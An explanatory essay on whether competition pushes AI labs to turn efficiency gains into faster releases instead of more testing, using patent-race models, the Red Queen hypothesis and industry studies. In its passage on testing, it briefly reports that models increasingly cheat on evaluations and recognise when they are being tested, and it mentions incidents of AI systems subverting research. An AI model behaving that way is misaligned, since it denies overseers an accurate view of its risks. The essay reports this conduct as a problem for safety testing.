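# Does competition turn AI efficiency gains into speed instead of caution?

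## What can a developer do with an efficiency gain?

An efficiency gain is a fall in the labour, time or compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI models run on) needed for a given amount of work. Companies now use AI to write code, run experiments and check software, which leaves less of that work for people. Frontier labs, which develop AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, use their own models in the same way. The effect can be large. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported an outside estimate that the lab Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

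A developer can use the time it saves to deliver new capabilities or products sooner. It can also widen its safety margin, the protection beyond the minimum a product should need, through extra testing, spare time or a delayed release. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) describe both possibilities in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. Automating routine work could free researchers to oversee what the AI systems produce, but the researchers could also spend the time advancing capabilities, which would create more to oversee.

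The claim is that competitive pressure, the loss a firm expects if it moves more slowly than its rivals, leads developers to choose speed over caution. People inside the labs make this claim too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately developing AI more slowly than resources allow. The petition, which Jack Clark of Anthropic reproduced on his website, describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

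"Speed instead of caution" could mean three things, and one can be true of a lab without the others. The lab might do less safety work. It might do more safety work but with a smaller safety share, meaning the fraction of its staff, time or compute that goes to safety. Or its safety share might hold steady, or even rise, while the danger grows faster than the safety work does.

### An invented release cycle

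Suppose a developer needs 16 weeks to build a new model and 4 weeks to test it, so it releases a model every 20 weeks. AI then halves the building time to 8 weeks, while testing still takes 4 weeks. The developer could keep its 4 weeks of testing and release every 12 weeks, keep the 20-week cycle and test for 12 weeks, or cut testing to 2 weeks and release every 10 weeks.

| | Releases per year | Testing per release | Testing as share of time | Testing per year |
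|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gain (16 + 4 weeks) | 2.6 | 4 weeks | 20% | 10.4 weeks |
| Release every 12 weeks (8 + 4) | 4.3 | 4 weeks | 33% | 17.3 weeks |
| Keep the 20-week cycle (8 + 12) | 2.6 | 12 weeks | 60% | 31.2 weeks |
| Release every 10 weeks (8 + 2) | 5.2 | 2 weeks | 20% | 10.4 weeks |

With the 10-week cycle, each model gets half as much testing as its predecessors did, which most people would call a loss of caution. But the share of time spent on testing and the number of testing weeks per year stay the same, so a developer that published only those two figures would appear not to have changed.

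By contrast, the 12-week cycle looks more cautious than it is. Its testing share rises from 20% to 33% only because building takes less time. Each model gets no more testing time than before, and models arrive 67% more often. Only the 20-week cycle turns the whole gain into a safety margin, and its testing increases by every measure.

Whether the 12-week cycle is more dangerous than the old one depends on something the table leaves out, namely how much danger each release carries. The usual way to express this is a hazard rate: the chance per unit of time that an event happens, if it has not happened yet. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, an economic model of competing labs, gives the example of a hazard of 1% a month, which over a year adds up to about an 11% chance of catastrophe. (It comes to slightly less than 12% because the later months matter only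 if the earlier ones passed safely.)

Suppose each of the invented developer's releases carries a 1% chance of a serious accident after 4 weeks of testing. The annual risk is then about 2.6% with the old cycle and about 4.3% with the 12-week cycle. Both the risk and the amount of testing per year rise by 67%, so testing keeps pace with the risk. But if each new model is also more dangerous than the last, 4 weeks of testing per release won't keep pace.

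### What would count as evidence

An absolute fall in safety work is the easiest thing to look for. Fewer safety staff, less compute for safety research or fewer weeks of testing per model would be evidence of a fall, and growth in all of them would be evidence against it. But these measure only inputs. If AI speeds up testing too, 2 weeks of testing in the 10-week cycle might find everything that 4 weeks used to find. Similarly, a safety team can shrink because AI does part of its work. Comparing what the tests catch before and after the change, such as the fraction of deliberately planted faults that testers find, would settle the question.

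Showing whether the safety share is falling requires the same measurement at two dates, with the same definition of safety work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported the company's estimate for one week, 13 to 20 July 2026. A later figure of 4% would support the claim that the share is falling, and 8% would count against it. The figures must also have the same denominator. Anthropic's 6% is a share of research and development compute, whereas the 5% that Gan assumes is a share of all compute, including what serves customers. Anthropic also cautioned that safety research often needs far less compute than training a frontier model, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A small share of compute could therefore accompany a much larger share of staff time. Chan and colleagues propose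 tracking researchers' time, headcount and compute separately, which seems right because the three could easily diverge.

The possibility that safety work grows more slowly than the danger is probably the most important of the three, and it is the hardest to observe. Chan and colleagues call the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets the "oversight gap". More staff and better monitoring tools raise the capacity for oversight, but a company may leave that capacity unused because of cost or negligence. Meanwhile, faster research produces more code and more decisions to review, and each decision may carry higher stakes. One of their proposed metrics comes close to measuring the gap directly. A lab would review past AI-generated code and analyses, count how many had defects, and sort them by how closely people had checked them. Rising defects at a constant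 level of checking, or more incidents of AI systems subverting the research process, would suggest that safety work is falling behind. A steady or falling defect rate as output grows would be evidence against this, unless the work had also become more consequential.

There are reasons to expect a lag even if a lab's safety share stays constant. Testing for the same number of weeks may reveal less than it used to. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on evaluations and learn to recognise when they are being tested (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) argues that more capable models have problems that short tests are more likely to miss, such as those that appear only over long tasks or when many copies work together.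 On that view, the minimum testing period should perhaps lengthen over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if developers replace their models twice as quickly, safety researchers who rely on AI help have half as long to use models of any given capability before stronger ones arrive.

In Gan's model, safety knowledge builds up month by month and lowers the danger of every later AI model, so a lab that develops quickly has less safety knowledge when it reaches each level of capability. In the worked scenario, labs at full speed face a 75% chance of catastrophe while AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Raising the share of compute that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25% lowers that chance to 53.6%, while slowing every lab to a coordinated pace lowers it to 4.1%. Gan presents these figures as illustrations, not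 estimates of the real risk. The contrast also depends on an assumption of diminishing returns, in which five times the safety compute yields only about 1.6 times the learning. If extra compute helped safety research more than that, the safety share would be a better guide to risk.

### Testing as the bottleneck

Before the efficiency gain, cutting one week of testing would have shortened the invented developer's cycle from 20 weeks to 19, or by 5%, and added about 0.14 releases per year. Once building takes 8 weeks, the same cut shortens the cycle from 12 weeks to 11, or by 8.3%, and adds about 0.39 releases per year. The week of testing is no less useful than before, but cutting it now speeds up releases more.

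This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing: the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. Building took up 80% of the original cycle and doubled in speed, so the developer works 1.67 times as fast overall. Even if building took no time, the 4 weeks of testing would limit the overall speed-up to a factor of five. Cutting testing by one week would then shorten the cycle by a quarter.

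*When AI builds itself*, an essay Anthropic published in June 2026, describes how human code review became a bottleneck once AI models began to write most of the company's code. A developer can respond to such a bottleneck without checking less. According to the essay, Anthropic now has an automated reviewer read every proposed change to its codebase. When the company looked back at the bugs that had caused earlier incidents on claude.ai, it found that this kind of review would have spotted about one in three of them.

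A developer in this position can save time on testing in at least two ways. It can drop tests, or it can invest in making them faster, which is more worthwhile now than when building took most of the time. The choice likely depends on the kind of test. Code review is well suited to automation, but testing for a fault that takes six weeks of use to appear is not, and the only way to save time on that kind of test is to do less of it.

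### Speed without rivals

A firm without competitors might also choose speed. Suppose the invented developer has no rivals and each new release earns $5 million a week more than the one before. Releasing after 12 weeks instead of 20 then earns an extra $40 million. If the 8 additional weeks of testing would cut the chance of a serious accident from 3% to 1%, and an accident would cost the firm $1 billion, the testing would save an expected $20 million. That is less than the firm gains by releasing early, so it skips the extra testing.

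Skipping the extra testing might be wrong from everyone else's point of view. If the accident would also do $2 billion of damage to people outside the firm, the testing is worth $60 million in all, more than the $40 million it costs. An externality is a cost that one party's choice imposes on others, and that the party therefore ignores when choosing. The hazard externality is the part of the danger created by one developer's speed that falls on others. It can push a firm towards speed whether or not the firm has a rival.

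Impatience also favors speed, even without a race, because money now is worth more than money next year. In Gan's calibration this discount is small, 0.25% a month or about 3% a year, but the labs' payoff there leaves out what customers pay along the way, which is what motivates the invented firm. Users also gain from earlier access, and a firm may care about that for its own sake.

Some arguments for speed are based on safety. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that the strongest case for training smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI, though he warned against using this as an excuse for recklessness. Delay can also be dangerous. Gan separates the danger of keeping a model of a given capability in use, which builds up each month, from the danger of training a stronger one. If the only danger came from use, and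 it was the same at every level of capability, going slowly would only lengthen the exposure.

Competitive pressure matters when it changes what the firm would otherwise choose. If a new release in the example earned only $1 million a week more than the last, eight weeks of delay would cost $8 million. That is less than the $20 million the testing is worth, so a firm on its own would test. But if a rival would take $30 million of business from whichever firm released late, delay would cost $38 million, and the firm would release early.

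If both firms face these numbers, their early releases form a racing equilibrium, where no developer gains by changing its own pace while its rivals keep theirs. Both would be better off if both waited, since each would give up $8 million, save $20 million and lose no business to the other. But if they agreed to wait, either could gain $18 million by breaking the agreement. Axios sees this prisoner's dilemma in the labs' position. Both firms could escape it under a common rule that limits speed or sets a minimum of safety for every competitor at once. The rule would also slow the lone firm that was in a hurry for the revenue, though that firm would have no reason to welcome it.

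Fast releases and thin testing therefore look the same whether or not rivals caused them. Better evidence would come from seeing whether a firm eases off after a competitor drops out, falls behind or credibly slows down. Anthropic has said that it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A firm under competitive pressure would say this, but it is also easy to say while nobody else is slowing down.

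## Why might a firm that improves gain no lasting advantage?

In the last example, a firm that released late lost $30 million of business to its rival. That loss was fixed in the example, but in a real market it depends on how good the rivals are, and rivals improve too. The Red Queen hypothesis, which researchers who study firms borrowed from biology, describes what happens when each competitor's improvement makes things harder for the others.

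### From species to firms

Leigh Van Valen, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Chicago, proposed the hypothesis in 1973 to explain a puzzle in the fossil record. He used data on how long 25,000 groups of related organisms had lasted, according to Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*. His law of constant extinction, summarised in UChicago News' *Leigh Van Valen, evolutionary theorist and paleobiology pioneer, 1935-2010*, holds that a group's chance of dying out doesn't depend on how long it has already existed. If half of a set of species disappears within 2 million years, half of the survivors should disappear within the next 2 million. This is puzzling because, if evolution makes species better suited to their surroundings, one might expect the oldest groups to be the hardest to wipe out.

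Van Valen's explanation was that a species' surroundings consist largely of other species, which are also evolving. When a prey animal gets faster, its predators go hungry unless they get faster too, so they all change without becoming any safer. The name comes from the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay where she is.

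In 1996 William Barnett, an organisational theorist at Stanford, and Morten Hansen applied the idea to firms. In Barnett's account, managers "satisfice": they look for improvements only when results fall below a level they find acceptable, and they stop at the first change that brings results back to that level. Suppose a bank loses customers to a rival and its results suffer. Its managers look for a remedy, usually a small change to what they already do, and perhaps find a cheaper way to process loans. Now a stronger competitor, the bank takes customers from other banks. Once those banks' results have fallen far enough, their managers start searching too, and whatever they find eventually hurts the first bank.

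Even if no firm learns anything, competition can still leave each firm with stronger rivals on average, because it drives out the weaker ones.

### When every firm gets the same gain

Suppose four AI developers each release a model every 20 weeks, after 16 weeks of building and 4 weeks of testing. Market share is proportional to how often a developer releases, so each has 25%. AI then halves the building time, so a developer that still tests for 4 weeks can release every 12 weeks.

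If only one developer speeds up, its share rises to 36%. The advantage lasts until the others follow, after which each has 25% again. Customers get 67% more releases, but no developer has gained on the others. A developer also can't easily go back to its old pace, because if it returns to 20 weeks while the other three stay at 12, its share falls to 17%. Unlike a patent race, this competition has no end point after which the winner could slow down.

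Hard disk drive makers were in roughly this position. The amount of data that fit on a square inch of disk grew by about 30% a year until 1991 and by about 60% a year from 1992 to 1997. A firm that released a new drive too late could find no customers left for it. But a firm that released one first rarely stayed ahead for long, because its competitors soon had comparable drives. By 2003, product cycles had shrunk to between six and nine months.

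The example with four developers depends heavily on the assumption that the market stays the same size. If faster releases made the whole market 50% larger, the developer that kept its 20-week cycle would fall behind its rivals but earn as much revenue as before, because it would have 17% of a larger market. *Reining in the Red Queen* (Vermeij and Roopnarine, 2013) makes a similar objection to the biological version, arguing that living things can enlarge the supply of resources, so evolution isn't a contest over a fixed quantity. This probably matters for AI, where the market is growing quickly.

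If the slower developer's managers satisfice, they stop searching for improvements once results are acceptable, so the loop can pause if they are content with their old revenue. But managers often judge results against those of competitors, so their standard rises whenever a rival does better. A fall in market share from 25% to 17% would then set off a new search even if revenue had held up. A lab that compares itself with the best model on the market is therefore less free to stop searching than one that only aims to cover its costs.

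Vermeij and Roopnarine also doubt that mutual pressure usually produces continuous change. They modelled three species with one trait each, where a change in one species pushes each of the other two traits in either the same or the opposite direction, giving 64 possible combinations. All three species kept changing in one direction in only three combinations. In 53, every species ended up either staying the same or going back and forth, often because the pressures on it cancelled out. The remaining eight were mixed.

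That is a useful warning against assuming that competition always produces a race, but the proportion doesn't apply to business, because the 64 combinations aren't equally likely among firms that sell similar products to the same buyers. If every firm's improvement prompts the other two to improve in the same respect, all three keep improving. The pressures are more likely to cancel out where buyers want conflicting things, such as when some want a model that refuses fewer requests and others want one that refuses more.

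### How the models measure it

Barnett and his co-authors turned the loop into an equation that they could fit to the histories of real firms. In its simplest form, it is

failure rate = baseline rate × exp(*a* × own experience + *b* × rivals' experience)

The failure rate is a hazard rate, and the baseline is the rate expected from the firm's age, its current competitors and other observable facts. The researchers count competitive experience in rival-years, so a firm that faced four rivals in each of its first two years has 8 rival-years of experience. The rivals' experience is the sum of theirs. *a* is negative if past competition has made the firm more likely to survive, and *b* is positive if past competition has made its rivals more dangerous. The Red Queen hypothesis predicts both effects, but the equation doesn't require them to cancel out. Whether a firm is better or worse off depends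 on the size of the two effects and on how much experience each side has.

Barnett and Hansen's 1996 model separates the effects of recent and distant experience. They expected recent experience to help a firm survive and distant experience to harm it, because what a firm learned long ago may no longer apply. They also expected facing many different generations of rivals to harm a firm. A plausible reason is that a change that helps against one kind of competitor can be useless or harmful against another. Failure rates among Illinois banks supported these predictions.

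In *The Red Queen in organizational creation and development*, Barnett and Sorenson (2002) extended the analysis to growth and the founding of new banks, using the thousands of retail banks that operated in Illinois at any time from 1900 to 1993. The expected signs reverse for growth, because a stronger bank should grow faster. They found strong evidence that the loop led some banks to grow quickly and put heavy pressure on their rivals, and that it helped keep newcomers out. But it also appeared to leave banks relying on outdated strengths, which eventually slowed their growth and let new banks in. Improving therefore brought no lasting advantage, because rivals caught up and the improvement went out of date.

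### Which firms did competition strengthen?

Barnett and David McKendrick's 2004 analysis of disk-drive manufacturers gives a better sense of the size of the effects. It covers 171 firms worldwide between 1956 and 1998, and 157 exits from the market. The industry shrank from 86 firms in 1985 to 20 by 1998.

The total number of rivals worldwide had no detectable effect on whether a firm left the market, but the number of close rivals did. In an early version of the model, each additional domestic competitor with drives of the same size and capacity raised a firm's exit rate by about 7%, while one with different drives raised it by about 3%. Competitive pressure on a frontier lab may likewise depend less on how many AI companies exist than on how many sell a close substitute for its best model.

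In the preferred version, each rival-year a firm experienced while small lowered its later exit rate by about 1.2%. Fifty rival-years would lower it by about 45%. The estimated effect of experience gained while large was less than a third as big and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The other half of the loop also appeared only for competition that rivals had faced while small. Each rival-year of such experience among a firm's competitors raised the firm's own exit rate by about 0.4%. Over the range in the data, this adds up to an exit rate about 3.3 times the baseline. (The published text calls this an increase of 328%, but the coefficients imply a multiple of 3.28.)

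One rival-year of a firm's own experience therefore offset about three rival-years among its competitors. On average, a firm had about 11 rival-years of its own, and its competitors had 64 between them. Putting those averages into the equation gives an exit rate about 13% higher than if no firm had any experience. By this calculation, the typical firm ended up slightly worse off because its rivals' gains outweighed its own.

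The 13% is a rough figure, and the evidence for the rivals' half of the loop is fairly weak. The estimate is statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level. In an earlier version of the model, it shrank by only about a quarter when Barnett and McKendrick allowed domestic competition to intensify over time, but it was no longer significant even at that level. They also inferred learning from survival and never observed firms searching for improvements, so the results might look much the same if competition had simply eliminated weaker firms.

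The difference between small and large firms may be more relevant to AI labs. Large disk-drive makers were technologically ahead. In 1985, 79% of them sold drives of medium or high capacity, compared with 46% of small makers. Yet competition didn't seem to make them stronger. Barnett and McKendrick attribute this to market position, prestige and political connections, which protect a large firm and let it survive without responding to every rival. Such a firm can be more cautious than a small one if its managers want to be. Frontier labs are large, but their closest rivals are large too and sell similar products, so it is unclear how much of this protection they have.

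### Does the loop erode safety?

None of these studies measured safety, so concluding from them that competition makes firms neglect it requires a further assumption about what the market rewards. Barnett calls this a market's "logic of competition". *The Red Queen Among Organizations* (2008), a Times Higher Education review of his book, quotes him as saying that this logic determines who can compete, how they compete and "on what criteria they succeed or fail". The logic varies between markets and over time, and firms learn it by competing.

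Even disk-drive makers competed on dependable production as well as on being first. Computer manufacturers seldom gave a second chance to a supplier that launched a new drive but couldn't produce it in volume, so suppliers had to get better at production too.

The same loop could operate when firms compete on safety. Suppose hospitals choose diagnostic software mainly by its error rate. A developer that loses a contract because its software makes too many mistakes will look for better ways to test it. Once it finds them, its rivals have to match the new error rate or lose contracts themselves. An efficiency gain that made testing cheaper would then make safety improve faster. Regulators could have a similar effect by refusing to approve unsafe products, though a firm that only has to pass a fixed standard can stop improving once it passes. Buyers who compare products, however, might keep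 rewarding the safest one. A similar process may help explain why some earlier industries became safer while becoming more productive.

But buyers can only reward safety that they can observe and that matters to them. They seem likely to reward a firm for avoiding everyday failures, since a firm whose AI agent deletes a customer's files will lose customers. They seem much less likely to reward it for reducing the hazard externality, since the people at risk may not be customers, or for preventing accidents so rare that a careless firm can go years without one.

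An invented example shows how the rarity of accidents weakens the effect. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance each year of a ruinous accident and a 10% chance of being driven out of business by faster rivals. A careless developer has a 2% chance of the accident but only a 5% chance of being driven out. After ten years, about 32% of the careful developers would still exist, compared with 49% of the careless ones. If the industry started with equal numbers of both, about 60% of the survivors would be careless, even though no manager had decided to cut back on safety.

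The outcome depends on how much carelessness raises the risk of a ruinous accident. If it raised the annual chance to 8%, more of the careful firms would survive. But competition can favour careful firms only when an accident ruins the firm that caused it and spares the others. If one developer's accident destroyed the whole industry, careful and careless firms would go under together. The argument that the market will select for safety therefore looks weak for the most serious risks from AI, even if it is reasonable for ordinary reliability.

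### Experience from an earlier market

A firm that has become good at what its market rewards can struggle when the market changes. In *The Red Queen among Organizations*, Barnett argues that surviving competition makes a firm stronger only in the kind of market where it survived, but that managers tend to take a record of success as evidence that their firm would do well elsewhere. Barnett found support for this in the American computer industry, where a history of surviving competition made major changes more hazardous for a firm but also made its managers more inclined to attempt them.

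Something similar could happen with a lab's safety work. Suppose a developer has released ten models without a serious accident, using tests designed to catch harmful answers in short conversations. Its staff have good reason to trust the tests for that purpose. If the next model works unsupervised for days at a time, that record is much weaker evidence of safety, but managers may still conclude from it that the usual four weeks of testing are enough. Faster development makes this mistake more likely, because the models can change before the lab discovers that its tests are out of date.

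A change in what the market rewards could also hurt the developers that now do best. If a rule required every lab to show that its models were safe before release, a lab that had survived by releasing quickly would have little practice at this, while a slower, more careful rival might already know how. The fast lab would then have a reason to oppose the rule beyond the cost of complying, and the careful lab would have a commercial reason to support it.

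## What do patent race models say about cheaper research?

In Barnett's account of the Red Queen, managers look for improvements only when results disappoint them. Economists who model patent races assume instead that each firm works out how fast to go based on its costs, the value of winning and what it expects its rivals to do. Real managers probably fall in between, but the economists' assumption makes it possible to calculate how cheaper research changes firms' speed.

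### The basic race

Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) describes a race between identical firms for a single discovery. The first firm to make it takes the whole prize, such as the profits from a patent. A firm's spending buys only a hazard rate, in this case for the discovery rather than for an accident.

A hazard rate of 0.5 a year means an average wait of two years, although the discovery could come tomorrow or in a decade. If firms work independently, their hazard rates add up, and each firm's chance of winning is its share of the total. If one firm has a rate of 0.5 and another has a rate of 1, the average wait is eight months and the faster firm wins two times out of three. Extra speed eventually becomes more expensive, because the tenth research team adds less than the first.

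In Loury's model, firms pay for all their research at the start. In Lee and Wilde's *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (1980), they instead pay a running cost that stops as soon as anyone makes the discovery. This change reverses one of Loury's main conclusions, that each firm does less research as the number of competitors grows. Lee and Wilde found that each does more.

In an invented example, the prize is 100, the discount rate is 10% a year, and a hazard rate of *h* costs 50*h*², paid either once at the start or every year until the race ends.

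| Number of firms | Hazard rate per firm, paying at the start | Total | Hazard rate per firm, paying a running cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 1.39 | 0.81 | 2.43 |

A third firm makes the other two slow down if they pay at the start and speed up if they pay as they go. The total rises in both cases, so the discovery comes sooner. (The first rival makes a firm go faster under either arrangement. Loury's result, that each firm cuts back, applies once there are at least two in the race.)

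A firm that pays for its research at the start spends the same amount whether it wins or loses, so a new rival lowers the return on every unit of research. If the firm instead pays for as long as the race lasts, a new rival also shortens how long it has to pay. Staying in the race is also worth less because someone else may soon win, which makes finishing quickly more attractive.

Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, cautions against treating the two results as direct opposites, since one concerns a single payment and the other a yearly rate of spending. In the running-cost example, adding a third firm raises each firm's yearly spending, but the race ends so much sooner that each firm's expected total spending falls from about 16 to 13 in present value.

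Vickers also sketches a mixed case, in which a firm buys laboratories and equipment at the start and pays researchers until the race ends. Adding rivals then has an ambiguous effect. An AI lab fits this case because it commits money to data centres years ahead but can move staff and rented chips to other work if a rival wins. Cheaper coding and testing mostly reduce running costs, so Lee and Wilde's version seems the better guide to the effects of an efficiency gain.

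In these models, research can be faster than is best for society. Loury found that, for a given number of firms, each one invests more than is socially optimal because it ignores how its own effort lowers the other firms' chances of winning. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, likewise concluded that a market can produce "excessively fast research with insufficient risk-taking". They meant the risk that a research project fails, not the risk that its product harms someone.

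### Halving the cost of research

Suppose a firm pays a running cost of *ch*²/2 a year for a hazard rate of *h*. The prize is still 100 and the discount rate is still 0.1. An efficiency gain halves *c* from 100 to 50. These numbers are invented too, and the calculation isn't from any of the papers, though it uses Lee and Wilde's set-up.

If the firm's rivals have a combined hazard rate of *a*, being in the race is worth

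value = (100*h* − *ch*²/2) / (0.1 + *h* + *a*)

The numerator is the expected prize money per year minus the cost of research. Dividing by the denominator turns this yearly amount into a present value, allowing for the discount rate and the chance that someone ends the race.

Raising *h* by a small amount adds 100 − *ch* per unit to the top line and 1 per unit to the bottom line. At the firm's best choice, this leaves the ratio unchanged, which requires 100 − *ch* to equal the ratio itself. The first-order condition is therefore

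*ch* = 100 − value

Vickers derives the general form, in which the marginal cost of research equals the prize minus the value of the firm's position in the race (leaving aside any fixed cost). That value is subtracted because a discovery ends the race, so the firm gains the prize of 100 but gives up a position that was already worth something.

For a lone firm, *a* is zero and the condition becomes *h*² + 0.2*h* − 20/*c* = 0. For two identical rivals, *a* equals *h* and it becomes 1.5*ch*² − (100 − 0.1*c*)*h* − 10 = 0. Solving both equations before and after the efficiency gain gives these results:

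| | Hazard rate per firm | Value per firm | Research spending per firm per year | Average wait for the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone firm, *c* = 100 | 0.36 | 64.2 | 6.4 | 33 months |
| Lone firm, *c* = 50 | 0.54 | 73.0 | 7.3 | 22 months |
| Two rivals, *c* = 100 | 0.70 | 30.4 | 24.2 | 8.6 months |
| Two rivals, *c* = 50 | 1.36 | 31.8 | 46.5 | 4.4 months |

When research at any given pace costs half as much, the lone firm speeds up by about half and its value rises by 8.8. The two rivals almost double their speed, but each firm's value rises by only 1.4. They also nearly double their yearly research spending, despite the lower cost.

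The first-order condition explains why. Halving *c* would double a firm's hazard rate *h* if the firm's value before finishing didn't change. For the lone firm, cheaper research raises that value, so its gain from finishing falls from 36 to 27 and it has less reason to hurry. Cheaper research would also raise the value for each of the two rivals, but the other rival speeds up too, which removes most of the benefit. Each rival's gain from finishing therefore stays at almost 70, and its hazard rate nearly doubles.

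If both firms had stayed at 0.70, each would have been worth 38.5, a gain of 8.1. But a firm whose rival stays at 0.70 can raise its own value to 41.6 by speeding up to 1.36, which lowers the rival's value to 26.6. Neither can safely hold back alone, so both end up at 31.8, a gain of only 1.4, or about a sixth of what they could have had. The lone firm also speeds up, but only because doing so raises its value above the 71.2 it would have been worth at its old pace.

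These firms would benefit more from a common rule after the efficiency gain than before it. If they agreed on a single pace to maximise their joint value, they would choose 0.27 before the gain and 0.40 after it. When they race, their pace is 2.6 times the agreed pace before the gain and 3.4 times after it.

A firm also gains much more from cheaper research if its rival doesn't get the same saving. If only one firm gets it, that firm's value rises from 30.4 to 40.6, while its rival's falls to 23.0. The rival speeds up slightly, to 0.77, although its own research is no cheaper. Once the rival has the same tools, the first firm's value drops back to 31.8. The four developers in the Red Queen example lost their gains in the same way, but here the firms also end up spending more on the race.

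These results depend only partly on when firms pay for their research. If two rivals pay at the start, under the same cost formula, each raises its hazard rate by about 42% instead of 96%, but still keeps only about a fifth of the gain it would have had at its old pace.

The size of the second prize matters much more. Suppose the losing firm receives 50 when the winner finishes, perhaps because customers also buy the second-best product. When the cost of research halves, each firm still speeds up, from 0.42 to 0.77. But its value rises from 57.6 to 61.4, about four-fifths of the gain it would have made by staying at its old pace. The rivals still turn cheaper research into speed, but they waste much less of the savings on trying to beat each other. AI labs that come second still sell their models, so the winner-takes-all version probably exaggerates the competitive pressure on them, unless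 they expect one lab to pull permanently ahead.

### Races in which one firm can get ahead

In the basic patent race model, no firm is ever ahead, because a firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment (the hazard rate) depends only on its current effort. A firm that has searched for five years is no closer to the discovery than one that has just started. Vickers points out that such models aren't properly races, since past effort counts in a race.

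*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) covers races in which past effort counts. In its simplest model, each firm's chance of discovery grows with its experience, and research is profitable for one firm but not for two that both persist to the end. Under these conditions, the firm that starts first, even by the smallest margin, faces no competition.

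A tiny lead can be decisive. Suppose one lab starts a month before another, and competing to the end becomes worthwhile only for a lab with at least 20 months of experience. The leader reaches that point first and then will not quit. The follower, with only 19 months of experience, can expect only losses from continuing, so it would drop out. Because it can foresee this at the start, it never enters, even though discovery is partly luck and its chance of winning would have been almost as good as the leader's.

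Competition returns if the follower can overtake the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues show this with a two-stage race in which a firm that is behind can get lucky and finish the first stage before its rival. A delay in learning about a rival's progress can have the same effect, because the follower can get ahead before the leader notices and responds. The shorter the delay, the closer the outcome is to one in which the follower gives up at once.

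This gives cheaper research a second way to increase speed, which is to keep the follower in the race. The follower gives up only because the race can't be profitable for both firms. If research costs fall far enough that both can expect a profit, the follower has no reason to leave, and the leader loses the security of having no rival. An efficiency gain that every lab shares could therefore keep weaker labs in a race they would otherwise abandon, while a gain that only the leader has could drive them out.

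Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Competition affects its behaviour only in the first stage, if at all. The stronger firm need not be the one closest to the finish, because strength also depends on how much a firm values the prize, how impatient it is and how efficiently it makes progress. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation, compares the leader to a boat that blocks the wind of those behind it. The boat only has to keep the others from overtaking and doesn't need more sail.

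That 1985 model did not include luck. Harris and Vickers added it in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) and found that the leader tries harder than the follower, and that both try harder as the gap between them narrows. Grossman and Shapiro found something similar for a two-stage race in *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987), where both firms intensify their research if the follower catches up. So a leader may work less hard than it would in a close race and still work harder than the follower.

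Laboratory experiments partly support this pattern. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) paired people in races where each could choose no research, a low level or a high level. In theory, tied players should both choose the high level, while a player two or more steps ahead should choose the low level and the other should do none. On average, tied players put in the most effort, followed by leaders and then followers. But Zizzo's earlier test of the 1987 model, *Racing with Uncertainty: A Patent Race Experiment*, found that leaders did not invest more than followers who were close behind, and that the race did not become a near-monopoly as the gap widened.

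Theory doesn't always favour the leader either. Gilbert describes a model by Ulrich Doraszelski in which a firm's accumulated knowledge gives it a chance of success even when its current spending is low. The leader can spend less and rely on what it already knows, and the follower may spend more to catch up. Müller and Upmann (2026), in *Returns to Scale and Strategic Regimes in Innovation Races*, add that competition makes firms invest earlier if one firm's research largely substitutes for another's. If their research is sufficiently complementary, the advantage of moving first disappears and they invest at the same time.

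The most plausible lesson for an AI lab is that how safely it can slow down depends on its distance from its closest rival. A lab with a clear and visible lead could use part of an efficiency gain for extra testing with little risk of losing its position. Two labs that are level, or that can't tell who is ahead, could do this much less safely. Even a clear leader may be able to do it only for a while, because slowing down lets rivals close the gap, and the models predict that the leader will then speed up again.

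### The inverted U

If close rivals race and distant ones give up, more competition needn't always mean more innovation. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) looked for a turning point in data from 1973 to 1994 on 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. They measured competition as one minus the average profit margin after subtracting the cost of capital, so an industry with no such profit would score 1.

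Innovation first rose with competition and then fell. The coefficients of the preferred model imply a peak at a competition level of about 0.947, or a margin of roughly 5%. Compared with that peak, they imply about 36% fewer patents at a margin of 10%, where competition is weaker, and about 31% fewer at a margin of 1%, where it is stronger.

Innovation can affect competition, for instance if a successful inventor drives out its rivals, so Aghion and colleagues also used changes in competition caused by privatisation, the European single market and action by the competition authorities. The curve hardly changed. It had the same shape when they replaced patents with research spending, but the sample was much smaller and the result wasn't statistically significant.

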